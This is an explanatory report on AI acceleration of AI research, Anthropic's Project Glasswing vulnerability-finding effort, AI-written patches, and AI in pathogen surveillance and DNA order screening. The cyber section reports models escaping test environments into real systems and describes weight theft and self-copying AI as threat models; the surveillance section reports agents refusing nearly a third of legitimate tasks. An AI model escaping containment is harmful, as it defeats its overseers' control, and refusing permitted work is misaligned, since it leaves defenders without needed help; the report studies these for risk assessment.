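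The estimate is quite uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's main figure as 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other companies reduced the figure to 1.4. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster.

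*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. On a simple reading, if progress is now twice as fast as before, it would be about 1.2 times as fast without the AI. METR also saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year. In a separate review of Anthropic's August risk report, METR agreed that the company's July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

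In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks a naive extrapolation puts full *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems drive their own development, less than a year away. But METR mostly measured progress on tasks with clear answers. Researchers who tested agents on whole research projects reported in July 2026 that the agents could do the engineering but struggled with other critical parts of the work. They saw the same failures in a second model with different scaffolding.

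These findings are reasonably consistent. AI agents are very good at trying variations and running experiments, which could greatly speed up a company's work even if people still have to do the rest. Such help is especially useful to capabilities researchers, because much of their work aims to raise a score.

A simple calculation shows how this could leave safety behind. Suppose agents make gradable research ten times faster and do nothing for the rest. If a field's gradable share is *p*, its overall speed-up is

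1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/10).

The same agents speed up a field more when more of its work is gradable. For example, if 80% of capabilities research and 40% of alignment research were gradable, capabilities research would go about 3.6 times as fast and alignment research about 1.6 times as fast. These shares are invented, and Carlsmith points out that capabilities research also has hard-to-grade parts, which companies have strong reasons to work on. Progress on those parts could help alignment as well.

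Chen and colleagues expect alignment research to slow down for another reason. Their agents could make many attempts because each took only half an hour of training, but more dangerous faults may show up only when a model works on its own for days. If each experiment took two days, five agents would complete five attempts in the time that the August study allowed for about 150. Faster AI progress makes the problem worse, since a sweet spot that would have lasted two years would last only one if progress were twice as fast.

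More agents will not help much with problems that nobody knows how to grade. Wen and colleagues think the main bottleneck is shifting from generating and testing ideas to designing good evaluations. Small teams could work on that now, for example by building hidden tests for faults that no public test covers, or by finding out when a quick experiment predicts the result of a slow one. Such work also seems less likely to speed up AI development in general than building better research agents, which can pursue almost any goal that can be scored.

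## AI systems that find and repair software flaws

Finding software flaws suits AI agents because, as with some alignment experiments, a computer can grade the result by checking whether the program fails in the way the agent predicted. On CyberGym, an academic test of this skill, the share of flaws that AI models could find rose from under 20% in early 2025 to over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). Repair is much slower because somebody has to confirm each flaw, write a fix that breaks nothing else, and get people to install it.

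### How weak software could lead to a catastrophe

Most break-ins harm one organisation, which then recovers. The argument that software security matters for existential risk depends on a few less ordinary cases.

Software flaws can allow someone to steal a powerful AI model. Anyone who copies a model's *weights*, the numbers that training produces, can run the model without the developer's monitoring and train away its refusal to help with, for example, a biological weapon. The developer cannot recall the copy. In 2023 Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and somebody posted them publicly about a week later. That leak did not involve a software flaw, so better code would not have stopped it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the research organisation RAND, lists 38 ways to steal weights, some of which rely on people rather than code.

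The LLaMA leak shows that model weights can escape and spread. The claim that stolen weights could lead to catastrophe is an inference, and its strength depends on how far the stolen model is ahead of freely available ones. For example, if those models catch up in six months, the thief has had an advantage for only about that long.

Another worry is that an AI system outside human control could break into poorly defended networks to get money or computing power, or to copy itself. Part of this has happened. Anthropic's *Security* page lists a July 2026 report on three cases in which a Claude model reached the internet from a test environment and got into real systems. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports similar incidents with models from Google, OpenAI and Meta, mostly by basic methods. But the models were taking security tests, so breaking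 into computers was roughly what people had asked them to do. The incidents show that test environments can fail to contain models, but they are not evidence that a model has tried to escape its developers and survive on its own.

The third concern is critical infrastructure. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects AI-powered attacks on the country's infrastructure within two years, according to its *Cyber chief* (2026). A long blackout would be terrible, but people could rebuild, so it would not be existential by Bostrom's standard unless it set off something worse, such as a war between nuclear states or a failed response to a pandemic. The policy institute IAPS calls AI hacking ability a national security risk in *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* (2026), which is easier to defend than a claim about extinction.

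Secure software also protects other tools on which safety may depend, such as AI treaty inspectors.

### Project Glasswing

The largest attempt to give defenders a lead began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it declined to release to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic expected other developers to catch up soon, and some of them might be less careful. According to a report cited by Fortune (2026), Anthropic had privately told senior officials that the model made large-scale attacks much more likely that year.

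So Anthropic gave the model to organisations that maintain important software. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. (*Open-source* software is code that anyone can read and reuse, and volunteers maintain much of it.)

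The early finds showed how much old code people had trusted without good reason. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg. Automated tests had run FFmpeg's faulty line five million times without detecting the flaw.

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water and healthcare. It estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) said that neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, any other developer yet had safeguards strong enough for a general release. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

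By that count, the first partners had a nine-week head start, and those who joined in June had a week at most. The software industry normally allows 90 days to fix a single flaw before publishing it.

The safeguards extended the lead, though. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says that its public models block most security work, while vetted professionals can apply for fewer restrictions, a form of differential access. The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) reports that since August, business customers have also been able to have the stronger Mythos 5 scan their code and see its findings without using the model directly. In June, Anthropic guessed that many rivals would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. By that guess, the lead would last 8 to 14 months from April,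 and in early December 2026 it may be about to end.

### From discovery to installation

In the open-source part of the project, a flaw passes through these stages:

1. Claude scans the code and produces a *candidate*, which may or may not be a real flaw.
2. One of six outside security firms tries to reproduce the problem, judges how serious it is and writes a report. Anthropic skips this check for some candidates, for example when maintainers have asked for everything.
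3. The maintainers receive the report privately. They normally have 90 days before the details become public. If they release a fix sooner, publication usually follows about 45 days after the fix, so that users have time to update.
4. The maintainers write a *patch*, a change to the code that removes the flaw, and release it.
5. Everyone who runs the software has to install the new version.

Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard with totals for every stage except the last. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) records some of the totals for 22 May. Anthropic published others that day in an update also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026).

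| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by people | 1,752 (serious flaws only) | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 (serious flaws only) | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Installed by users | Unknown | Unknown |

By November, the outside firms had looked at about one in six candidates. Nearly two-thirds of the reports had gone to maintainers without an independent check. Maintainers had patched about 12% of what they received, up from 6% in May.

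In May Anthropic gave three reasons for the small number of patches. Most reports were less than 90 days old, Anthropic had probably missed some patches that maintainers released quietly, and the maintainers were overloaded, with some asking it to slow down. The age of the reports no longer explains much. Even if all 629 patches were for flaws reported by May, more than half of those flaws would still be open, unless a great many turned out to be duplicates.

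Between May and November, maintainers received about 650 new reports of these flaws a month and patched about 100. At that pace, clearing the remaining 4,458 would take almost four years, even if no new reports arrived. The actual time could be shorter, because some don't need fixing and maintainers may well speed up, but the gap shows that patching is the bottleneck.

The delay matters because attackers are looking for the same flaws. Suppose, for illustration, that each unpatched flaw has a 1% chance per day of being found by an attacker. After two weeks, the average time that Anthropic says a serious flaw takes to patch, the chance is about 13%. After 90 days it is about 60%. Better AI raises the daily chance of finding a flaw for attackers and defenders alike. People do find the same flaws independently. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*,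 found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

Installing a fix adds further delay. Infosecurity Magazine reported in October 2026 that, by Moody's figures, flaws under active attack typically take three months to patch. A public fix also reveals that a flaw existed, so users who don't update may be worse off than before.

### What each total counts

Anthropic and its critics have published very different numbers for what looks like the same project, mostly because the numbers cover different things.

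| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| More than 10,000 (May) | Serious flaws that about 50 partners found, mostly in their first month |
| At least 129,000 (October) | Verified flaws of any severity that partners found from April to July, from a survey of some of them |
| 5,500 (October) | Verified flaws from Anthropic's own scans of open-source code since April |
| 37,966 (November) | Everything Claude flagged in open-source code, before any check |
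| 629 (November) | Reported open-source flaws with a patch, by Anthropic's dashboard |
| 217 (November) | Entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, as counted by VulnCheck |

The 129,000 and 37,966 figures therefore cover different software. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that more than 33,000 of the verified flaws were serious, and that the true impact was probably at least five times higher because only some partners had answered the survey. That estimate assumes that the other partners had similar results, but those with impressive results may have been more likely to reply. The figure also counts flaws found, not flaws fixed, and outsiders cannot check it.

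The harshest count comes from VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) compares the 217 fixes with 37,966 "reported findings" and calls the result a staggering failure. VulnCheck has a commercial interest in being the main source for such numbers, but it uses public records that anyone can recount. The comparison is weak because Anthropic had not sent most of the 37,966 candidates to maintainers, who can't fix flaws they haven't heard about. The 5,087 reports are a fairer base, and the share of them fixed is 4% by VulnCheck's count and 12% by Anthropic's.

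The ledger and the dashboard show nearly the same number of reports. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) gives VulnCheck's count of 4,866 ledger entries that Anthropic had reported but not marked as fixed. Adding the 217 gives 5,083, four fewer than on the dashboard.

They differ on the number of fixes, and neither has explained why. One possible reason is that the ledger publishes details of a flaw only after its disclosure period ends, which can be weeks after the patch. The difference matters for VulnCheck's most damaging claim, that Anthropic recorded only 15 more fixes in the two months to November. Over roughly the same period, the dashboard's total rose by 208, from 421 to 629. Progress was slow by either count, but probably faster than VulnCheck claimed.

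### Are the findings any good?

In June, the security expert Bruce Schneier objected in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that almost none of the flaws had a patch and that Anthropic was asking people to trust data it would not release. He also flatly denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. One of his readers pointed out that he couldn't know this without the unreleased data.

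Schneier's claim was only about finding flaws, which is a different ability from exploiting them. In its May update, Anthropic accepted that many public models could already find large numbers of flaws, though not the most sophisticated ones, but said these models were worse than Mythos Preview at exploiting flaws. If Mythos Preview's main advantage was in exploiting flaws, Schneier may have been right about finding them, and Anthropic still had a good reason to restrict the model. Restricting it would mainly have kept a dangerous ability from attackers, while defenders could have used public models to find many of the same flaws.

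The outside firms confirmed 94.2% of the candidates they reviewed, which is Anthropic's headline measure of quality. That figure includes duplicates and real bugs that maintainers don't intend to fix, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026). By September, Claude had rated 91.5% of one set of flaws as high or critical in severity, but the maintainers had rated only 51.3% of the same set that high.

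Reports have fared even worse with curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Its maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, and his colleagues rejected 19 of 34 reports from Anthropic as not being security flaws, confirmed six as minor and had yet to decide on nine. These came through OSS Scanner, a service Anthropic launched in October that sends reports to projects without human review, so they don't directly contradict the 94.2%, but they do show the value of that review. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) acknowledges that many projects already have more reports than they can handle, and recommends the service only to those that are keeping up.

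Anthropic has also reported the same flaw to maintainers more than once. In November it lowered its count of reports after finding that many were duplicates of one another. More than a quarter of the ledger's 7,349 entries are now marked as duplicates or withdrawn.

Large organisations report much better results. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found two Firefox versions earlier with an older Claude model. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of internet traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, and thought the false alarm rate was better than that of human testers. Several partners told Anthropic that they were finding bugs over ten times faster. These accounts reach the public through Anthropic, which has an incentive to feature satisfied partners over disappointed ones. Mozilla's account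 is the most convincing because its figure is for flaws that were fixed.

Both sets of experiences can be true. Mozilla and Cloudflare have paid staff who know the code and can dismiss a bad report in minutes. A volunteer who gets 45 reports has to find time for each one, and ruling out a wrong report may take as long as confirming a right one.

VulnCheck also checked whether attackers had used the flaws. It traced 442 entries in the standard public catalogue of software flaws to Anthropic, about 0.5% of those published in 2026, and knew of attacks on only two. VulnCheck takes this as a sign that the danger was oversold, but its records would also show no attacks on a flaw that maintainers fixed before any attacker noticed it, so the low number is weak evidence of how much harm the project prevented.

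### Patches and proofs written by AI

If repair is the bottleneck, the next step is to have AI write the patches. The US defence research agency DARPA tested this in its AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025. Seven teams built systems that worked without human help on real open-source programs in which the organisers had planted flaws. Together the systems found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43. They also found 18 flaws that were already in the programs and produced patches for 11 of them. DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task.

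In the contest, the systems patched 80% of the planted flaws they found, while maintainers have patched 12% of the flaws that Anthropic reported to them. AI has improved greatly since 2025, so a lack of skill at writing patches can't explain the difference. A patch counted in the contest once it passed the organisers' tests, but the maintainer of an open-source project has to understand the change, accept it, and support it for years.

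Claude Security, an Anthropic product, scans a company's code and drafts instructions for fixing each flaw, which the user then works through with the model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Security is now in public beta*. In the three weeks after its launch, companies used it with an ordinary public model to patch more than 2,100 flaws in their own code. By the same date, maintainers had patched 97 of the flaws that Anthropic's scans had found in open-source code.

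Maintainers have good reason to read AI patches closely. A test can show that a patch fixed a particular failure, but the patch may have broken something that no test covers. The Hacker News cites studies by 1Password and Veracode which found that AI-written patches can introduce new security problems. If a project accepted 1,000 such patches and 2% of them created a new flaw (an invented rate), it would fix 1,000 known flaws and add 20 undiscovered ones.

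Formal verification offers a stronger guarantee than testing because a mathematical proof covers every input the program could receive, not just the ones tried. The best-known example is seL4, the core of an operating system, which researchers in Australia proved correct in 2009. The program had about 8,700 lines of code, the proof ran to some 200,000 lines, and the work took around 20 person-years. In a later DARPA trial, professional hackers who controlled one computer on an unmanned helicopter running seL4 could not reach the aircraft's flight controls.

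Proving code correct took 23 lines of proof for each line of code, which was too much work for most projects. That is changing because AI systems can now write long mathematical proofs that a computer checks. A patch with a valid proof would also save maintainers work, since they could trust the checker without reading every step of the proof.

People would still have to read the specification, the statement of what the program is supposed to do, because a proof only shows that the code matches the specification. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a security library on billions of devices, that would have let an attacker pass off a fake website as a real bank's. A proof could have ruled this out, but only if somebody had first written down exactly what makes a website's identity valid. The proof of seL4, an operating system kernel, also assumed that the hardware worked properly.

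A cheaper improvement is to rewrite old programs in *memory-safe* languages, which stop a program from using parts of the computer's memory that it shouldn't. Anthropic lists this among the jobs its partners could give to Mythos. About two-thirds of the catalogue entries on its dashboard in November were memory errors that such languages mostly prevent. A rewrite removes a whole class of mistakes without anyone having to report and patch each one, but it also produces a lot of new code to review.

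### The attacks of autumn 2026

Until the autumn, defenders seemed to be keeping up with attackers. As late as 3 November, the NCSC's annual report described record patching and no matching rise in attacks on the newly found flaws. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, quotes the NCSC's head, Richard Horne, as saying that Linux developers had patched over a thousand flaws in the previous month. That is more than the total on Anthropic's dashboard, so Glasswing is only part of a much larger effort. Horne still warned of a "real prospect" of an unprecedented rise in incidents.

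Three weeks later, the NCSC reported that it had already seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, across several sectors (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were combining security-testing software with cheap open models, or with commercial models after buying access from illegal resellers. One such tool was reportedly used in an attack on the European Commission.

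The NCSC added that none of the weaknesses behind these attacks was new. The attackers were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but they exploited weaknesses that organisations already knew how to fix. Finding more unknown flaws could not have stopped them, however well Anthropic's partners had used their months with Mythos. It would have helped if ordinary organisations had installed updates and followed standard security practice sooner, but Glasswing did little to speed up this last stage.

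Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, had explained in September why that stage lags, quoting the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that offensive problems are technical and defensive ones are political. An attacker can run an AI agent unsupervised and accept that it will sometimes break things, but a hospital can't take that risk with its own systems, so somebody has to approve each step.

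Most partners with enough staff to use the head start seem to have done so. There is much less evidence that it has helped volunteers or the millions of organisations that only run other people's software. In October Anthropic (2026) conceded that the project had not yet reduced the risk enough, and announced more help for infrastructure operators and open-source projects. The project's first budget had offered up to 25 times as much in credits for using the model as in donations to the people who maintain the code. The credits could cover writing patches as well as finding flaws, but couldn't be used to pay maintainers to review the patches.

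AI companies and their customers already pay for tools that find software flaws, and those tools improve with every new model. But few businesses will pay to maintain a small library that thousands of others use for free, or to help a water company test an update before installing it. By Forethought's test of what the market neglects, a funder's extra money would speed up this maintenance and testing the most.

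Defenders may not have much time left. On 1 December the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), after two AI models solved the hardest hacking exercise that the AI Security Institute had built. The exercise contained no deliberately planted flaw, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). The NCSC wants organisations to connect less of their equipment to the internet and to install patches within hours.

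## AI systems that detect and block dangerous pathogens

Most disease tests can detect only known pathogens. A newer method reads all the genetic material in a sample, so it can also reveal unknown viruses, and AI systems help scientists sort through the results. AI could also help companies refuse dangerous DNA orders and researchers develop vaccines sooner. In each case, AI speeds up only part of the process, and transport, laws, clinical trials or officials' decisions often take longer than that part.

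### How sequencing can reveal an unknown virus

Laboratories usually look for a virus with a PCR test, which makes many copies of one chosen piece of genetic material if the sample contains it. PCR is cheap, but somebody has to choose the piece in advance. *Metagenomic sequencing* reads fragments of genetic material from everything in the sample, and software then works out which organisms they came from. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2026) thinks this broad sequencing could detect even new or engineered organisms. Sequencing has historically been slower and more expensive than PCR, but its cost has fallen.

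A new virus may share parts of its genetic code with a known family, so software can recognise it as a relative. Software can also track whether an unfamiliar sequence is becoming more common, or search for signs of genetic engineering. These methods matter most for an infection that spreads widely before anyone falls seriously ill. The research group SecureBio Detection, formerly the NAO, gave the example of a virus like HIV that spreads faster. Doctors might see nothing unusual for a long time, and no laboratory would have a test for it.

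A sample goes through these steps:

1. Field staff collect wastewater from a city's sewers, or swabs from people's noses.
2. Couriers take the samples to a laboratory, where staff extract the genetic material and prepare it for sequencing.
3. A machine reads millions or billions of short fragments.
4. Software identifies the familiar fragments and flags a small number that need a closer look.
5. An AI model examines the flags, settles the clear cases and passes the rest to a scientist.
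6. The scientist tells public health officials about anything worrying, and they decide what to do.

AI helps most with reviewing the flagged fragments. SecureBio, the non-profit that runs the detection group, was collecting so much data that its scientists risked being unable to review even the small fraction that was flagged. It now gives frontier models the flagged fragments, some background on each, a search tool to compare them with public databases, and written criteria for judging them (SecureBio, 2026). This has cut the scientists' workload by about 80%, so the same people could keep up with roughly five times as much data.

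AI agents do much worse when they have to plan the whole analysis. In *BioSecBench-Surveillance*, Bhasin, Flyangolts and colleagues gave agents 100 tasks that a human analyst might face, with only the raw data and context the analyst would have. LatchBio's *Benchmarking AI Agents on Pathogen Genomic Surveillance* reports that the agents passed between 14% and 50% of the tasks, depending on the model and its scaffolding. They usually chose sensible software but then used it poorly or misinterpreted the results. They passed only 20% of the tasks on spotting anomalies, where an agent has to decide whether a weak signal is real without knowing what to look for. Detecting an unknown pathogen would require this skill, though newer models may do better.

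Some agents also refused nearly a third of the tasks, while others refused none. Safeguards against misuse may therefore block some people trying to detect an outbreak.

IFP, an American think tank, argues that the United States could transform its detection of new threats within two or three years by combining metagenomic sequencing with frontier AI. Results so far partly support this. AI can already handle far more routine flags than people could, but a scientist still has to judge the strangest ones.

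### SecureBio's network

SecureBio sequences wastewater with university laboratories and other partners in a network called CASPER, which SecureBio's *Scaling a robust approach to pathogen early warning* introduces as a possible foundation for national monitoring. Under its old name, the Nucleic Acid Observatory (2025) reported 31 sampling sites across 19 American cities. *Deep untargeted wastewater metagenomic sequencing from sewersheds across the USA* (2026) describes the network's first large data release, which contains 1,206 samples from 27 sites. By March 2026 the network had published 1.3 trillion sequenced fragments, more than half of the metagenomic wastewater data in the main public archive.

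The network's most impressive detection was a single measles case in an area with more than a million people. By March, it had detected measles 21 times. SecureBio says it doesn't know how many cases the network missed, so the system's reliability is still unknown. The network also found mumps near an international airport, but the sequence exactly matched a vaccine strain used outside the United States, so it probably came from a recently vaccinated traveller. A PCR test that detected mumps without identifying the strain could have caused a needless investigation.

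In Boston, SecureBio had collected more than 16,000 nasal swabs by the same date. The swabs contained four coronaviruses other than the one that causes Covid, and more than a dozen types of the common-cold rhinovirus. The team could reconstruct nearly the whole genome of many of these viruses.

All of these are known viruses. Detecting them shows that the method can find pathogens nobody specifically searched for, but the network has not reported catching a new human pathogen before doctors did. That is hard to demonstrate because dangerous new pathogens are rare. SecureBio plans to test for classes of virus that its laboratory methods might miss, and to hire outsiders to look for weaknesses.

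Wastewater also contains a huge amount of genetic material from harmless microbes, which can make a virus hard to detect. McLaren (2026), in *Metagenomic sequencing of composite airplane wastewater for surveillance of emerging viruses*, explains that the amount of this background material can matter more than whose waste is sampled. In early tests, human viruses made up a much larger share of the genetic material in waste from aircraft toilets than in city sewage. Aircraft samples would also cover the travellers most likely to bring in a new disease.

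The network's main weakness is speed. It typically takes about fourteen days to turn a sample into a result that someone can act on. Its record in March was seven days, for a measles sample. The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, has since given SecureBio $17.2 million to cut the time to three days within a year, extend the nasal swab programme to three more cities, and test the system further.

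Little of that improvement depends on better AI. SecureBio expects most of it to come from moving samples faster, automating laboratory work, preparing several samples at once and starting the computer analysis sooner. The laboratory can already process more than 80 samples a week, but it has run well below that because the materials are expensive. Nobody has yet met the three-day target, but SecureBio says reaching it is mostly a matter of operations rather than new research, which makes it more believable than a target that relies on a scientific breakthrough.

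OpenAI has an interest in the work of a separate SecureBio team, which tests AI models, some before release, to see whether they could help people cause biological harm. An unfavourable result could hurt OpenAI. SecureBio says the testing team has its own leadership and budget, that the grant can pay only for detection, and that the funder has no control over what any part of SecureBio researches or publishes. These are sensible protections, but SecureBio might still hope for another grant. Publishing enough of its test methods for outsiders to check the results would be a useful further safeguard, where this would not help anyone misuse them.

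According to Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI*, the foundation also favours defences that work against any pathogen, because AI could help people create a wide range of biological threats. This reason is plausible, since a detection system that recognises only listed pathogens would miss many of those threats.

### The value of eleven days

If the number of infections doubles every *d* days, a response that comes *t* days earlier faces fewer infections by a factor of

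2^(*t*/*d*).

If infections double every three days, responding eleven days sooner means about 12.7 times fewer infections (2^(11/3)) when the response begins. The table is for an outbreak in which 1,000 people are infected on the day field staff take the sample, and officials respond as soon as they get the result.

| Days from sample to response | Doubling every 3 days | Doubling every 7 days | Doubling every 30 days |
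|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2,000 | 1,350 | 1,070 |
| 7 | 5,000 | 2,000 | 1,180 |
| 14 | 25,400 | 4,000 | 1,380 |

The benefit is much larger for a fast outbreak than for a slow one. For a virus that takes a month to double, gaining eleven days reduces infections by only about a fifth. That might be closer to the HIV-like case that helped motivate the network, where noticing the virus while it was still rare would matter more.

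Noticing a rare virus takes more sequencing. SecureBio's *Our Research on Wastewater Sequencing Sensitivity Now in The Lancet Microbe* describes a measure called RA(1%), the share of fragments that would come from a pathogen if 1% of people had it. The number of fragments to expect is roughly

total fragments × RA(1%) × (percentage of people infected).

Suppose RA(1%) is one in 100 million, an invented figure, and the laboratory reads 10 billion fragments. It would expect 100 fragments from the virus when 1% of people are infected, and 10 when 0.1% are. If it read twice as many fragments, it would expect the same number from the virus when half as many people were infected, which is one doubling time earlier.

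For a virus that doubles every three days, twice as much sequencing would allow detection three days earlier. Detecting it eleven days earlier this way would take 12.7 times as much sequencing, whereas faster couriers and laboratory work could save those eleven days with no extra sequencing. For a virus that doubles every thirty days, doubling the sequencing would allow detection a month earlier, a far bigger gain than faster couriers and laboratory work could provide. A network meant to detect both kinds of virus needs to spend money on both sequencing and speed, and the grant does include more sequencing.

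### When nobody responds

These gains depend on officials acting on the result. If they don't trust the sequencing and wait until hospitals report unusual cases on day 20, about 102,000 people will be infected by then, given a three-day doubling time, whether the laboratory sent its warning on day 3 or day 14. Officials would also lose the whole improvement if they spent eleven days debating a day-3 warning, because they would then not act until day 14.

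A false alarm in 2025 shows how this could happen. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Why Metagenomic Surveillance Requires Investment in Decision-making Support, Not Just Technology* (2026), a contractor found fragments of the Covid virus in American wastewater alongside material that looked synthetic, and warned that it could not rule out something malicious. The contractor's report reached public health leaders just before a holiday weekend, was full of technical terms, and did not explain how or why the sample had been tested. Experts needed several days to establish that the material was contamination from sequencing, a step that could by itself take longer than SecureBio hopes to spend on the entire process.

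A larger network will have more alarms like this. If a laboratory analysed 80 samples a week and wrongly raised a serious alarm on a hypothetical 1% of them, officials would get about 42 false alarms a year. New pandemics might come decades apart, and officials who had investigated dozens of false alarms could easily dismiss a real one. Many local officials have already lost trust in BioWatch, an American programme that tests the air for biological attacks, because of its false alarms.

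Even a correct detection of a pathogen doesn't always mean that people are infected. In 2024, testing in several places found genetic material from H5 bird flu in wastewater, which led to expensive investigations. The material turned out to come from milk processing plants and water from washing farm vehicles, not from infected people.

The Johns Hopkins researchers recommend deciding in advance how worried to be about different findings, who should hear about each one, who has authority to act, and how quickly. They also want staff to rehearse, and officials to have plain-language messages ready in case an alarm turns out to be false. As a cheap first response, officials could retest the sample and order a PCR test for the new sequence, since PCR is still the best way to look for one known target in many places at once. SecureBio is discussing how to shorten the time needed to produce such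 a test.

PulseNet, an American network that tracks food poisoning, is a good precedent. It introduced genome sequencing together with standard methods, shared data systems and training for local staff. Researchers credit this with preventing an estimated 270,000 illnesses and saving $500 million a year. Food poisoning is easier to handle because the bacteria are known and officials can recall a contaminated product, but the case shows that sequencing can be useful when people know what to do with the results.

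### Screening orders for DNA

Screening requests for custom-made DNA could prevent some outbreaks. Researchers routinely order this DNA from specialist companies, and laboratories can also buy benchtop machines to make it themselves. A screening system compares the requested sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and toxins. The company also checks who the customer is, and staff investigate if either check raises a concern.

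Screening of synthetic DNA orders began mostly as a voluntary practice. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) traces the concern partly to 2006, when somebody bought a fragment of smallpox DNA from a company that had not checked the order properly. Suppliers then formed a consortium with common rules, and in 2010 the US government published voluntary guidance.

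The United States adopted a stronger policy on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that researchers who receive federal money for the life sciences will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must verify its customers, report suspicious orders, keep records for at least eight years and use screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested. New benchtop machines must run only jobs that approved software has authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. Researchers who break the rules could lose federal funding for up to five years, and one person's violation can count against a whole institution.

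The requirements take effect in stages and will not fully apply until October 2027. Even then, they won't cover private laboratories, companies or individuals who take no federal money. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that about 25% of American research on human pathogens falls outside federal funding. Suppliers may screen all their customers anyway, but a company with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. Bills in both houses of Congress would close this gap.

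Other countries have similar gaps or larger ones.

| Place | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| United States | Binding on federally funded life scientists, in stages until October 2027 |
| United Kingdom | Voluntary guidance, with a law under discussion |
| European Union | A proposed law would cover all suppliers, with adoption expected in 2027 |
| New Zealand | A bill with a screening requirement has stalled |
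| China | No national policy, though the largest suppliers say they screen |

The UK government's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* is addressed to everyone who makes or uses synthetic DNA in the country, but following it is voluntary. Ministers are considering whether to require screening by law, according to The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026). An international technical standard has existed since 2024, but *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* notes that no country has to adopt it. *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* points out that the scrutiny an order gets can therefore depend more on where it is placed than on how dangerous it is.

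American rules could still have effects abroad. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that American customers buy 30–40% of the world's synthetic DNA, so foreign suppliers have a strong reason to meet American requirements. They think rules for the whole American market could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of global orders. The current policy covers fewer orders because it leaves out private buyers.

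The Chinese journalist 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, relays what American experts told the journal *Science* about new US rules on synthetic DNA. Drew Endy of Stanford welcomed the move from voluntary to verified screening but doubted that NIST would get enough money for its new duties. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that the policy does not control machines already in laboratories, although it encourages manufacturers to buy them back. She considers screening necessary but also wants more spending on vaccines and hospitals, since screening cannot stop a natural pandemic.

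*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad et al., 2026) sets targets for 2030. More than 80% of suppliers should screen both orders and customers, and 90% should recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Public information should also leave a malicious buyer unsure which suppliers might miss an order. This uncertainty is essential because a buyer who knew which suppliers did not screen could avoid every check. If the buyer chose at random and 80% of suppliers screened well, four attempts in five would meet a proper check.

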